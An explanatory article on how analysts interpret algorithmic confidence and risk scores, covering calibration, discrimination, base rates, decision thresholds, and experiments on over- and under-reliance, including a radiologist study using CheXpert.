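# How analysts work with algorithmic confidence scores: designs, displays and evidence on over- and under-reliance

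## What a confidence score tells an analyst

Seismic stations, hospital scanners and computer networks produce far more data than people can look through, so software picks out possible signals and often attaches a number or label to each, such as 87% or "probable". The number or label is a *confidence score* if it is an estimate of how likely that particular output is to be right. An *analyst* is anyone who judges what the signal means, such as a radiologist, seismologist, call screener or security analyst. Working out whether analysts give these scores the right weight takes both arithmetic and psychology, starting with the arithmetic.

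Early on 26 September 1983, a siren went off at a Soviet early-warning base near Moscow, where Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer. Satellites that look for the infrared glow of missile engines had triggered a "launch" alert, and the system rated its reliability as "highest". Four more alerts followed. Petrov recounted the night thirty years later in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). Radar operators told him that they had registered no missiles, but they were only a support service, and protocol required him to base his decision on the computer readouts. He also found the alert suspiciously strong, because a target had to pass 28 or 29 "checkpoints" and he doubted that this one could have. He telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction, and 23 minutes later no strike had come.

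Most alerts of this kind have the same parts: a signal, an output, a score, context, a decision and a record. In Petrov's case, the signal was light reaching a satellite. An investigation later traced it to sunlight reflecting off the tops of clouds, according to a Washington Post report quoted by the National Security Archive, a document collection at George Washington University. The output was "launch" and the score was "highest". Petrov got context from the radar operators. Asking them was *contextual validation*, which means checking an output against information that the algorithm did not have or did not use. A recorded decision that departs from the algorithm's output is an *override*. Petrov's record was the weak part, because his superiors reprimanded him for mistakes in the logbook. The label "highest" was not tied to a frequency, so he could not learn from it how often alerts with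 that label had been right. Thirty years later, he put the odds that night at 50-50.

### Who sees the output, and when

Petrov worked in the most common arrangement, in which the algorithm filters and the analyst confirms. Reviewers of gunshot alerts also work this way, and seismic analysts who monitor nuclear tests mostly do too. The analyst can reject false alarms but won't see events the algorithm missed unless someone also searches the raw signal.

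In a second arrangement, the analyst judges first, then sees the output and may revise. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), which reviews earlier experiments, reports that this order reduces reliance on wrong recommendations, while people who see the recommendation first decide faster and feel more confident. In a variant, the output stays hidden until the analyst asks for it. Judging first takes extra time on every case, even easy ones, but it provides a record of what the analyst thought before seeing the output, which can be used to measure reliance.

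Elsewhere the score is used for *triage*, which means deciding which cases get human attention, how much and in what order. Some breast-screening programmes work this way. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) treats triage of chest X-rays as a delegation problem in which, depending on the algorithm's prediction, a case can go to a radiologist alone, to a radiologist who sees the prediction, or to the algorithm alone.

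Finally, the institution can hide the score. Experimenters do this to get a baseline, as Agarwal and colleagues did in two of the four conditions under which their radiologists read the images. A working system may show a flag without its number. It may also supply evidence without a verdict, one of seven modes of interaction between people and AI that *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) lists. Real systems mix these arrangements, and can use a score for triage without showing it to the analyst who gets the case.

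### Two ways for a score to be good

Suppose detector A produces 100 outputs, scores each one 60%, and gets 60 of them right. Its scores are perfectly *calibrated*, meaning that each score matches the percentage of outputs with that score that are right. But they have no *discrimination*, which is how well scores separate right outputs from wrong ones, so an analyst can't use them to choose among the outputs. The example comes from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026), a paper about false statements by language models.

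Detector B has the opposite fault. It gives a score of 99% to each of the 60 right outputs and 90% to each of the 40 wrong ones. Its discrimination is perfect, since any threshold between the two scores removes every error. But its calibration is very poor, because outputs scored 90% are never right and the average score is about 95%, although only 60% of outputs are right. An analyst who takes B's scores at face value will accept all 40 errors. An analyst who has worked with B for months, and has found out afterwards which outputs were wrong, may learn to reject those scored 90%, but no amount of experience will help with A.

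The second fault is familiar in medicine, where a model can rank patients correctly by risk yet overestimate every patient's probability of disease. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) gives this example and cites a review in which discrimination was reported for 63% of published models and calibration for only 36%.

Researchers usually measure discrimination by the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. For calibration, they commonly use the expected calibration error. They sort outputs into bins by score, take the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of outputs that were right, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by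 the number of outputs in it.

Confidence scores with similarly low calibration errors can differ greatly in usefulness. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of getting a confidence score from a language model. Their calibration errors were 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, which were not statistically distinguishable. But a score based on how consistently the model answered had more than double the *resolution* of the confidence the model stated in words. Resolution, which is related to discrimination, measures how far the success rates at different score levels are from the overall average. The comparison is rough because the pooled figures for the three scores did not cover the same questions.

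If a score discriminates poorly between right and wrong answers, an institution that filters by it will lose many right answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. Withholding its low-scoring answers until only 5% of the remainder are wrong discards 52% of the right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in the literature for realistic factual questions, the loss is still about 28%, and it falls below 5% only at 0.95 or more. These figures are simulated, but the same problem applies to any detector whose right and wrong outputs get similar scores.

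*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used calibrated confidence scores to choose between a human answer and one from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on each question. The human answers came from more than 420 online participants. The chosen answers were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. The gain was small partly because the model was wrong and the human answer right on only 8.9% of the questions. The scores also could not identify those questions, because the model's confidence was distributed in much the same way over its right and wrong answers.

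### Confidence in the output, or risk of the event

Some analysts see *risk scores*, which look like confidence scores but show, as a number or rank, how likely it is that the thing being looked for is present or will happen. Child-welfare screeners, for example, see risk scores.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) illustrates how a risk score relates to a confidence score. It studies models that judge whether another model's answer contains a fabrication. Each judge returns a probability p that it does, which is the risk score. If p exceeds 0.5, the label is "fabricated"; otherwise, it is "not fabricated". The confidence score is the probability that the chosen label is correct. A risk of 3% therefore gives the label "not fabricated" with 97% confidence, while a risk of 97% gives the label "fabricated", also with 97% confidence.

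An analyst who sees "97%" without knowing what it measures could mistake 97% confidence that nothing is there for a 97% risk. A low risk score can also be mistaken for low confidence, when it may mean high confidence that nothing is there. Confidence in the label is lowest when the risk is near 50%. Ranks can mislead too, because the top-ranked case is riskier than the rest but the event may still be unlikely.

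### Rare events

A detector catches 99% of true events and misfires on 1% of everything else. The *base rate*, which is how often the thing looked for occurs among all the cases examined, is 1 in 1,000. Out of 100,000 cases, then, 100 are real and the detector catches 99 of them. The other 99,900 cases set off 999 false alarms. The analyst receives 1,098 alerts, of which 99 are real, or about 9%. As a formula (Bayes' theorem):

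P(real | alert) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

The detector is still right about 99% of all cases, because nearly all of them are non-events that it correctly does not flag. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise 99% accuracy while an analyst correctly complains that ten out of eleven alerts are false.

Even experts find this hard. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example of breast-cancer screening. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, about 7% of the women who test positive have the disease. Physicians asked for that figure often answer 80%, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect.

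The base rate also explains why a score calibrated on one mix of cases misleads on another. Developers often test a detector on a collection in which half the cases are real, because testing on rare events is slow. In 1,000 such cases, the same detector flags 495 real ones and 5 false ones, so 99% of its alerts are right and a score of "99%" on each alert is perfectly calibrated. If the same detector is then used where 1 case in 1,000 is real, its alerts still carry the "99%" score, but only 9% of them are right.

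The correction is simple for anyone who knows both base rates: convert the score to odds, then multiply by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. A score of 90% is odds of 9 to 1. If it was calibrated where half the cases were real, it corresponds to 50% where one case in ten is real, and to less than 1% where one in a thousand is. This method assumes that real events and false ones look the same in both places, which can easily be untrue in a new hospital or on a noisier street. Because the correction doesn't change the order of the scores, a change in base rate alone can ruin calibration without affecting discrimination.

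von Felten and colleagues tried out a related problem on people. Their 46 online participants sorted fictitious patients into common cold, influenza and dengue fever with the help of an algorithm. One version had learned from balanced data and another from data with too many dengue cases, of the sort that an outbreak would produce. The skewed version made participants worse at telling when to follow the advice. They were lay people with invented cases, so the result says little about how a clinic would fare.

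### When to act

A 9% chance that an alert is real may be plenty. Let p be the probability that the event is real, cFP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and cFN the cost of a miss (a false negative). Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × cFP, because the action is wasted whenever the event is not real. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × cFN. Acting is the cheaper course when

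p > cFP / (cFP + cFN)

Agarwal and colleagues build their model of the radiologist's choice on the same rule, written in odds: act when p/(1 − p) exceeds cFP/cFN.

Suppose the detector from the base-rate example monitors a computer network, where a false alarm takes one hour to investigate and a missed intrusion causes twenty hours of work. The threshold for investigating is then 1/21, or 4.8%. An alert with a 9% chance of being real is above it, so the analyst should investigate, even though about ten in eleven such alerts will be false. If a miss caused only five hours of work, the threshold would be 1/6, about 17%, and the same alert would not be worth investigating on its own. If both errors took the same amount of time, the threshold would be 50%. A system that labels everything above 0.5 as positive therefore treats the two errors as equally serious, perhaps without anyone noticing.

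Contextual validation can move a case across the decision threshold. Suppose a second sensor stays quiet in 20% of real intrusions and 95% of false alarms. If the analyst checks it and finds it quiet, the odds of an intrusion are multiplied by 0.20/0.95, and the probability falls from 9% to about 2%. That is below the threshold of 4.8%, so the analyst can close the alert. This calculation is valid only if the two sensors err independently, so a second opinion based on the same image or log is weaker evidence than it seems.

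This reasoning requires a probability that matches how often such predictions are correct. If the analyst had taken the printed "99%" as the true probability, the quiet sensor would have lowered the estimate only to about 95%, and no plausible weighting of the two possible errors would have justified closing the case.

### Trust, reliance and the agreement rate

Trust is an attitude, while *reliance* is what the analyst does with the output, whether accepting, changing or rejecting it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure both, separates them because a person can trust a system highly without assessing its advice, or trust it little and have to use it anyway.

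Questionnaires about trust are poor evidence about reliance, because experiments have changed how much people rely on an AI without clearly changing how much they say they trust it. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and Lee, 2024), online participants guessed where photographs of cities were taken, with advice from an AI. The AI was right 70% of the time in every version, but it stated its confidence too low, about right or too high. Among participants who got no help in judging those statements, people adopted the AI's answer in 40%, 57% and 70% of disagreements respectively, but their ratings of trust did not differ significantly. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025), calibrating the scores was not enough to bring non-experts' decisions into line with the model's predictions. Adding a correction based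 on how people misjudge probabilities did bring them into line, but answers to the question "Do you trust the model more?" stayed the same.

Counting how often analysts agree with the algorithm might seem to help. Suppose an algorithm produces 100 outputs on a yes-or-no question, and 80 are right. Two analysts, Ruth and Karl, each accept 80 of the 100.

| | Output right (80 cases) | Output wrong (20 cases) |
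|---|---|---|
| **Analyst accepts** | Correct acceptance: Ruth 80, Karl 64 | Over-reliance: Ruth 0, Karl 16 |
| **Analyst rejects** | Under-reliance: Ruth 0, Karl 16 | Correct rejection: Ruth 20, Karl 4 |

*Over-reliance* is accepting outputs that are wrong, and much of the literature calls it automation bias. *Under-reliance* is rejecting or discounting outputs that are right, which some papers call automation neglect or conservatism bias. Ruth and Karl both have an agreement rate of 80%, but Ruth makes neither mistake. Karl accepts four outputs in five regardless of whether they are right, so he over-relies on 16 of the 20 wrong outputs (80%) and under-relies on 16 of the 80 right ones (20%). He makes 68 correct decisions, fewer than the 80 he would have made by accepting everything. If a campaign against over-reliance made Karl reject more outputs without making him more selective, he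 would make even fewer correct decisions.

Under-reliance and over-reliance rates have different denominators, which matters when comparing published figures. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, found under-reliance on 3.9% of the occasions when correct advice could have helped, and over-reliance on 1.7% of the occasions when the team had started out right. Both rates were much higher in some situations. Over-reliance rose above 10% when the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, and under-reliance reached 64.5% when one of them repeated the team's own mistake.

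Even the full table doesn't show what the analyst would have decided alone. Karl may have accepted a wrong output because of the algorithm, or because he had read the signal the same way himself. Von Felten and colleagues point out that nobody can infer reliance from a case in which the person's first judgement and the advice already agree. Many experiments therefore use the judge-first arrangement and look only at disagreements. They measure how often people switch when they began wrong and the advice was right, and how often they hold firm when they began right and the advice was wrong. Ideally both shares equal 1. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes, among other measures, the weight of advice, which is how far a numerical estimate moves towards the algorithm's. An analyst who starts at 30%, sees 70% and settles on 40% has moved a quarter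 of the way. Like the agreement rate, the weight of advice doesn't show whether moving was wise.

Someone also has to know which outputs were right. Petrov found out in 23 minutes. Many institutions find out much later, or only for the alerts that an analyst accepted and somebody followed up. In the latter case, the bottom row of the table stays largely empty and under-reliance goes uncounted. Experimenters avoid this problem by using cases with known answers, but their studies lose some realism. Of the 22 experimental papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and only 2 used people with expertise in the domain or in AI.

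## Experiments that distort the score on purpose

An analyst usually sees an algorithm's answer and its confidence score together, so it is hard to tell how much each influenced the decision. Experimenters can isolate the score's effect by changing only the score and keeping the answers the same.

Earlier studies mostly tested whether showing people unaltered scores helped. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) gave people a model's predictions and tested the effects of adding confidence scores and explanations. People followed the model more readily when its score was above 80% and became sceptical when it was below 60%, so their trust matched the model's accuracy more closely. This alone did not improve their decisions, and the explanations had no noticeable effect on trust. A low score indicates that the model may be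 wrong, but it helps only people who know something the model does not and can therefore give a better answer.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) point out in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that such studies typically assumed the scores were well calibrated. Their own experiment deliberately broke the link between score and answer.

### Labels that fit the answer and labels that do not

In that experiment, 184 adults worked through 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. They answered each puzzle alone, then saw an adviser's answer with a phrase that described the system as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their answer. Fregosi and colleagues chose words because people disagree about how much confidence a percentage expresses. One earlier study treated 75% as high confidence and another treated it as medium. The adviser was really a script that gave the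 right answer on 10 of the 20 puzzles (50%), still much better than the roughly 26% that people in a pilot study got right unaided.

The label fitted the answer on eight puzzles, showing high confidence when the answer was right or low confidence when it was wrong. It did the reverse on seven puzzles and showed medium confidence on the other five. Between first and final answers, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points where the label fitted (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points where it did not (0 to 4).

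To measure over-reliance, Fregosi and colleagues use cases in which a person began with the right answer and then got wrong advice. They divide the odds of switching to the wrong answer by the odds of keeping the right one. If 1,000 answers include 20 such switches and 80 cases in which the person kept the right answer despite wrong advice, the odds are 20 to 980 and 80 to 920, and the ratio is 0.23. A ratio of 1 would mean that people switched as often as they kept their answer. For under-reliance, they use cases in which a person began with the wrong answer and then got right advice, and the ratio compares keeping the wrong answer with switching to the right one.

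| | Label fits | Label does not fit | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Over-reliance ratio** | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| **Under-reliance ratio** | 0.54 | 6.29 | 0.53 | 1.44 | 5.96 |

Some of the columns nearly repeat each other because of the design. When advice is wrong, a fitting label is always "low" and an ill-fitting one is always "high", so the over-reliance figures for fitting labels and for low labels describe the same cases. When advice is right, a fitting label is always "high". The table therefore reflects a single tendency to follow advice labelled "high" and disregard advice labelled "low", whether or not the advice is right.

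The low-confidence label was the most harmful. People who started with a wrong answer and received correct advice mostly kept their answer when the advice was labelled low-confidence. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports a similar result. In both of its experiments, an AI that understated its confidence led people to reject its advice, which reduced their gain in accuracy.

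Fregosi and colleagues call the fitting labels calibrated, but calibration is a property of a set of scored answers, not a single one. Labels that are high on every right answer and low on every wrong one discriminate perfectly, so the study's comparison is closer to one between perfect and reversed discrimination. Each participant also saw both fitting and ill-fitting labels from the same adviser. Participants followed the labels even though only 8 of the 15 high or low ones fit the answer, which is barely above chance.

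Participants rated advice with fitting labels as slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale), and Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people may have sensed the mismatch when labels did not fit. But the difference between high-confidence and low-confidence labels was about five times as large (2.48 against 1.87), so people seem to have valued the advice mostly for the confidence it expressed.

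The participants were members of the public solving puzzles, not analysts at work. They all got the same puzzles in the same order, with the same advice and label on each, so the effect of an unusually hard puzzle could be mistaken for the effect of its label. Fregosi and colleagues don't describe any feedback, and without it participants had little chance to learn how reliable the labels were.

### Learning what a score is worth

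Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, gave people that chance. Each of the 200 online participants watched 50 one-second animations of coloured dots. After each one, an AI said which colour had the most dots and gave a confidence score, rounded to the nearest 10%. The participant judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately. The colours in fact had equal numbers of dots, so the score was the only useful clue.

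The AI was right half the time, and each participant saw one of four patterns of scores. The table gives the median scores implied by Li and Steyvers's distributions, followed by participants' accuracy in the first and last ten trials.

| Pattern | Median score when AI is right | Median score when AI is wrong | Early accuracy | Late accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
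| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

The standard, overconfident and underconfident scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones equally well and differ only in how high they are. People adjusted to this difference. Those shown overconfident scores accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers at first and 19% by the end, while their acceptance of right answers reached 92%.

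The reversed scores were just as informative to anyone who flipped them back, but many people never did. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of the group that saw reversed scores got 60% or fewer of their judgements right, compared with fewer than 15% of each of the other groups.

Li and Steyvers explain these results with a model of how people convert a stated confidence c into v, the accuracy they perceive:

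logit(v) = b + w · logit(c)

The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, log(p/(1 − p)). It is zero at 50%, positive above that and negative below it. The intercept b is a person's baseline trust in the AI, and the slope w is their sensitivity to the score. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 accepts every score as stated.

On average, participants started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. A stated 50% has a logit of zero, so the perceived logit is just b, or about 65%. A stated 80% has a logit of 1.39, so the perceived logit is 0.60 + 0.69 × 1.39 = 1.56, or about 83%. Similarly, people would read 20% as 41% and 95% as 93%. They therefore start by reading low and middling scores as much higher than stated, and very high scores as slightly lower.

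With experience, baseline trust fell to −1.9 in the overconfident group and rose to 2.5 in the underconfident one. The first group therefore came to read a stated 50% as about 13%, and the second as about 92%.

Sensitivity rose to between 2.7 and 2.9 in the three groups where higher scores meant an answer was more likely to be right. It rose even in the standard group because those scores were not calibrated either. The distributions imply that an answer scored 60% was right about 96% of the time, so people had to learn to treat the score as stronger evidence than its face value. In the reversed group, average sensitivity ended at −2.15 among those who learned and 0.01 among the others. These model estimates suggest that the people who failed to learn had stopped using the score without discovering that they could use it backwards.

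The model also has a rule for how people learn. After each trial, g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The prediction error is δ = g − v, the gap between what happened and what the person expected. The person then adjusts:

new b = b + α_b · δ

new w = w + α_w · δ · logit(c)

The learning rates α_b and α_w set how much a person adjusts after one surprise, and they can differ depending on whether the AI was right or wrong on that trial. This way of updating is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which comes from research on Pavlovian conditioning.

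A person with the average starting values reads a score of 80% as an 83% chance that the answer is right. If the answer turns out to be wrong, the error is −0.83. In the overconfident group, the estimated learning rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for baseline trust and 0.05 for sensitivity. Baseline trust therefore drops from 0.60 to 0.22 and sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.63, so this person will read the next 80% as 75%. After a score of 50%, only baseline trust would have changed, because the logit of 50% is zero.

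Analysts who never get prompt feedback cannot learn in this way, because without g there is no error to learn from. Where institutions follow up only accepted alerts, an analyst who dismisses everything scored below 60% gets no further evidence about those alerts, so undeserved distrust of them can last indefinitely.

The task was also unusually easy to learn. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.998, far higher than any Yona and colleagues found for realistic factual questions. When the scores for right and wrong answers overlap more, a surprising outcome is more often due to chance, and people learn less from it. The participants also had no way to judge the dots for themselves, whereas a radiologist can read both the X-ray and the algorithm's probability.

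A temporary fault in confidence scores may be harder for people to handle than a constant one. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people judged whether a simulated question-answering system was right and bet up to 10 cents on each judgement. They saw 60 invented questions and got feedback after each. One group saw ten answers with well-calibrated scores, then five wrong answers with high scores, then 45 more with well-calibrated scores. This group bet 5 cents on average and judged the system correctly 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% in a group that never saw the fault. Showing five right answers with low scores instead did less harm.

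Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors. A single error had no statistically clear effect on bets. After nine, people won 118 cents over the rest of the game, compared with 207 cents without any. Their judgement partly recovered, from 72% correct up to the fortieth question to 84% after it, but their bets hardly rose. This is hard to reconcile with the learning rule of Li and Steyvers, because with fixed learning rates as high as theirs, 45 sound answers should have wiped out the effect of five bad ones. People may remember a run of confident errors as a reason for caution, or losing money may have made them more careful with it, since a bet measures willingness to take risks as well as trust.

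### Where changing the score did little

Other experiments found much weaker effects. In the experiment by Nizri and colleagues, calibration alone did not bring decisions closer to a model's predictions. In one task, 150 online workers saw a probability of rain and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people rated loan applications before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Participants learned the real outcome after each of 20 cases.

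Calibration reduced the expected calibration error from about 0.09 to below 0.01 for rain, and from about 0.06 to below 0.01 for loans. The original scores were therefore off by only six to nine percentage points on average, whereas the overconfident AI in Li and Steyvers's experiment typically put 50% on wrong answers. People may not notice an error of a few points, or may not care about it when deciding whether to cancel a picnic.

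Nizri and colleagues correlated each person's ratings with the scores that person saw. They calibrated the scores with isotonic regression, which maps raw scores through a curve that never falls and so largely preserves their order. Someone who grows steadily more willing to cancel as the score rises will therefore show much the same correlation before and after calibration. The correlation also can't show whether the decisions were any better.

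What did raise the correlation significantly, in both tasks, was a deliberate distortion. Prospect theory, a theory of choice under risk by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, holds that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. It describes the perceived value of a probability p as

f(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Nizri and colleagues set γ to 0.71, an estimate for people in the United States. At that value, a stated 10% feels like 17% and a stated 90% feels like 79%. Their correction inverts the function, so the display exaggerates the score. To make people feel 80%, for example, it shows about 90%.

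The right amount of exaggeration is uncertain. The value of γ came from a general survey, and the starting values in Li and Steyvers's model imply that people read 90% as 89%, which would need hardly any correction. Analysts who get feedback may also learn how reliable the exaggerated numbers are and discount them, which would undo the benefit.

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) made an AI look more confident than it was and found that this could make people's decisions more accurate. Fregosi and colleagues accept that result for simple settings but warn against the practice where stakes are high, because confident labels on wrong answers misled their own participants. Dhuliawala and colleagues object that the 2022 experiment did not follow people over time. An exaggerated score can push a hesitant person to accept good advice, but each confident error it produces may make that person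 more reluctant later.

People who know the subject themselves may hardly use the score. The 23 players in *AI, Take the Wheel* were experienced trivia competitors. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with scores and explanations, and then settled on a final answer. One researcher watched recordings and noted the reasons teams gave when they revised an answer with the AIs' help. Agreement between the AIs accounted for 54.8% of these revisions, the players' own knowledge for 35.0%, explanations for 4.4% and confidence scores for 2.2%.

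Teams had good reason to neglect the scores, since they were right 52.3% of the time when they did go by them. Different people had built the 16 AIs in the tournament, and their scores were not on a common scale. When asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. The count covers only the reasons an observer could pick up from the players' conversation, so the scores may have influenced players more than it suggests.

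The strongest effects come from experiments in which people had little other information to use and the scores were badly wrong. Li and Steyvers removed every other clue, and Fregosi and colleagues chose puzzles that most people could not solve. Effects were weaker for the trivia players, who had expertise and a second AI to compare, and for the rain forecasts, which were never far off. Most analysts have some expertise and some context, so they should depend less on the score than a person guessing at dots, but these experiments don't show how much less.

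### Adding reasons to the number

If a score alone helps little, an institution might also show the analyst reasons. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared probabilities with explanations on two kinds of problem in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They chose questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten, and assigned 20 students to each form of help.

On questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, the form of help made a large difference:

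| What students saw | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected the AI's wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations reduced both under-reliance and over-reliance. A change in general trust could not have done both, because students who merely trusted the AI more would also have accepted more of its wrong answers. The probabilities did not improve accuracy, and one likely reason is that the model often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers.

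The same comparison gave a different result on abstract visual puzzles, where adding probabilities, a written explanation or a heat map of the image to an AI's answer made no significant difference. Students without help got 24.6% right, and those with an AI's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5%. The rate of corrected errors was lowest with written explanations (16.2%) and highest with probabilities (37.5%), but the groups were so small that the difference could be chance.

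The students in this experiment did not use all the information in the AI's probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the answers would have been under a simple rule that accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart and otherwise kept the student's. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with the 60.5% the students achieved when they saw the same probabilities. The rule would have accepted 95.0% of the AI's right answers, while the students accepted 75.8%, though it would have corrected slightly fewer errors. Most of the students' lost accuracy therefore came from under-reliance. The rule's accuracy was calculated after the fact from the same students' answers, and its advantage might shrink on new ones.

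In a smaller experiment, Cohen and colleagues revealed the help in stages to 27 students. Accuracy on visual puzzles rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when the AI's answer appeared and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, when an explanation followed. The students' confidence hardly changed with the answer but rose with the explanation. Explanations can thus make people more confident without making them more accurate. This is a concern because an explanation can be readable and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer (Sun, 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*).

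The verbal and visual tasks used different AI models, whose explanations and probabilities differed in quality. The experiments therefore cannot establish that explanations suit verbal problems and probabilities suit visual ones, because the difference in models could also account for the results.

They do bear on an older question, whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two. Among Cohen and colleagues' LSAT groups, only the students who saw the language model's explanations beat the AI's own score of 60%. The trivia teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for their first answers and 77.6% for an imaginary player who always picked a right answer if either AI had one. The teams reached some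 answers that neither they nor the AIs had started with.

Another option is to show the features the AI has identified, so that the analyst can check whether they are there. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this with 705 online participants. A concept bottleneck model predicts which of a set of recognisable features are present, such as a striped chest on a bird, and then predicts a label from those features alone. Some participants saw only the label, some also saw the features, and some could switch a feature on or off and see how the label changed. No participants saw a confidence score or got feedback. The AI was right on eight items in ten.

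People telling two species of sparrow apart were 73% accurate without help, 79% with the label, 82% with the features and 83% with features they could change. Only the versions with features were significantly better than no help. About a third of those who could change features never did. Excluding these people, the group's accuracy was 86%, significantly higher than that of people who saw only the label. However, those who changed features may also have been more careful.

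With fraudulent emails the features were vaguer, such as "time pressure" or "operational tone", and all three versions of the AI's help gave similar accuracy overall. But on emails the AI got wrong, people who could see the features but not change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label.

Li and Steyvers's participants needed dozens of outcomes to learn how reliable a score was. Bogani and colleagues' participants had reason to doubt a particular output without feedback on earlier ones, because they could see that a bird's chest had no stripes. This kind of check works only if the features are easy to see and the analyst looks at them.

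People do seem willing to look at the evidence behind an AI's verdict. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Greta Warren and colleagues asked people to assess an AI's verdicts on factual claims. Each verdict came with a certainty score, an explanation and two extracts from the evidence that participants could open. The instructions described 1% as very low confidence that the verdict was correct, although when the only options are true and false, a score that low would favour the opposite verdict. The researchers varied the certainty, the type of explanation and whether the AI was right, and participants relied on the evidence across all these conditions.

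## Radiologists shown an algorithm's probabilities

Most people in the experiments on distorted scores had no professional skill at the task. Radiologists have years of training and can read an image without help, so they can weigh an algorithm's probability against their own judgment. Agarwal and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with 227 professional radiologists to study how they combine the two. They first released the study as a working paper in 2023 and last revised it in August 2026.

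The cases came from 324 past patients of Stanford's health system. The radiologist always saw the chest X-ray, either alone, with the algorithm's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the algorithm used. This information can settle questions that the image leaves open. For example, a cloudy patch may be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pneumonia the more likely cause, and the absence of a cough makes cancer more likely.

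Researchers at Stanford trained the algorithm, CheXpert, on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gave the probability that a patient had each of several conditions. These numbers are risk scores, so the uncertain ones are near the middle of the range. The radiologists gave their own probability for each condition on a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results concern two broad findings, airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

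### Reading the same patient again

Radiologists differ widely in skill and are expensive to hire. Giving the algorithm to only some of them would have required a very large sample, so Agarwal and colleagues compared each radiologist with himself or herself, in three ways.

In the first design, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients' cases, 15 in each of the four conditions, and never saw the same patient twice. This design shows whether the algorithm helps on average, but not how it changes a radiologist's view of a particular patient.

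In the second, 33 radiologists at VinMec, a Vietnamese hospital group, read the same 60 patients' cases in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart. The gap, called a *wash-out period*, was meant to let them forget what they had seen and answered before. It seems to have worked, because radiologists moved towards the algorithm's prediction when it was on the screen but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

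In the third design, 35 radiologists read 50 patient cases without the algorithm and then again with it. This order kept memory of the algorithm's predictions from affecting the unassisted reading, but the second reading may differ from the first for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. The three designs gave similar results, so a weakness in any one of them is unlikely to explain the findings.

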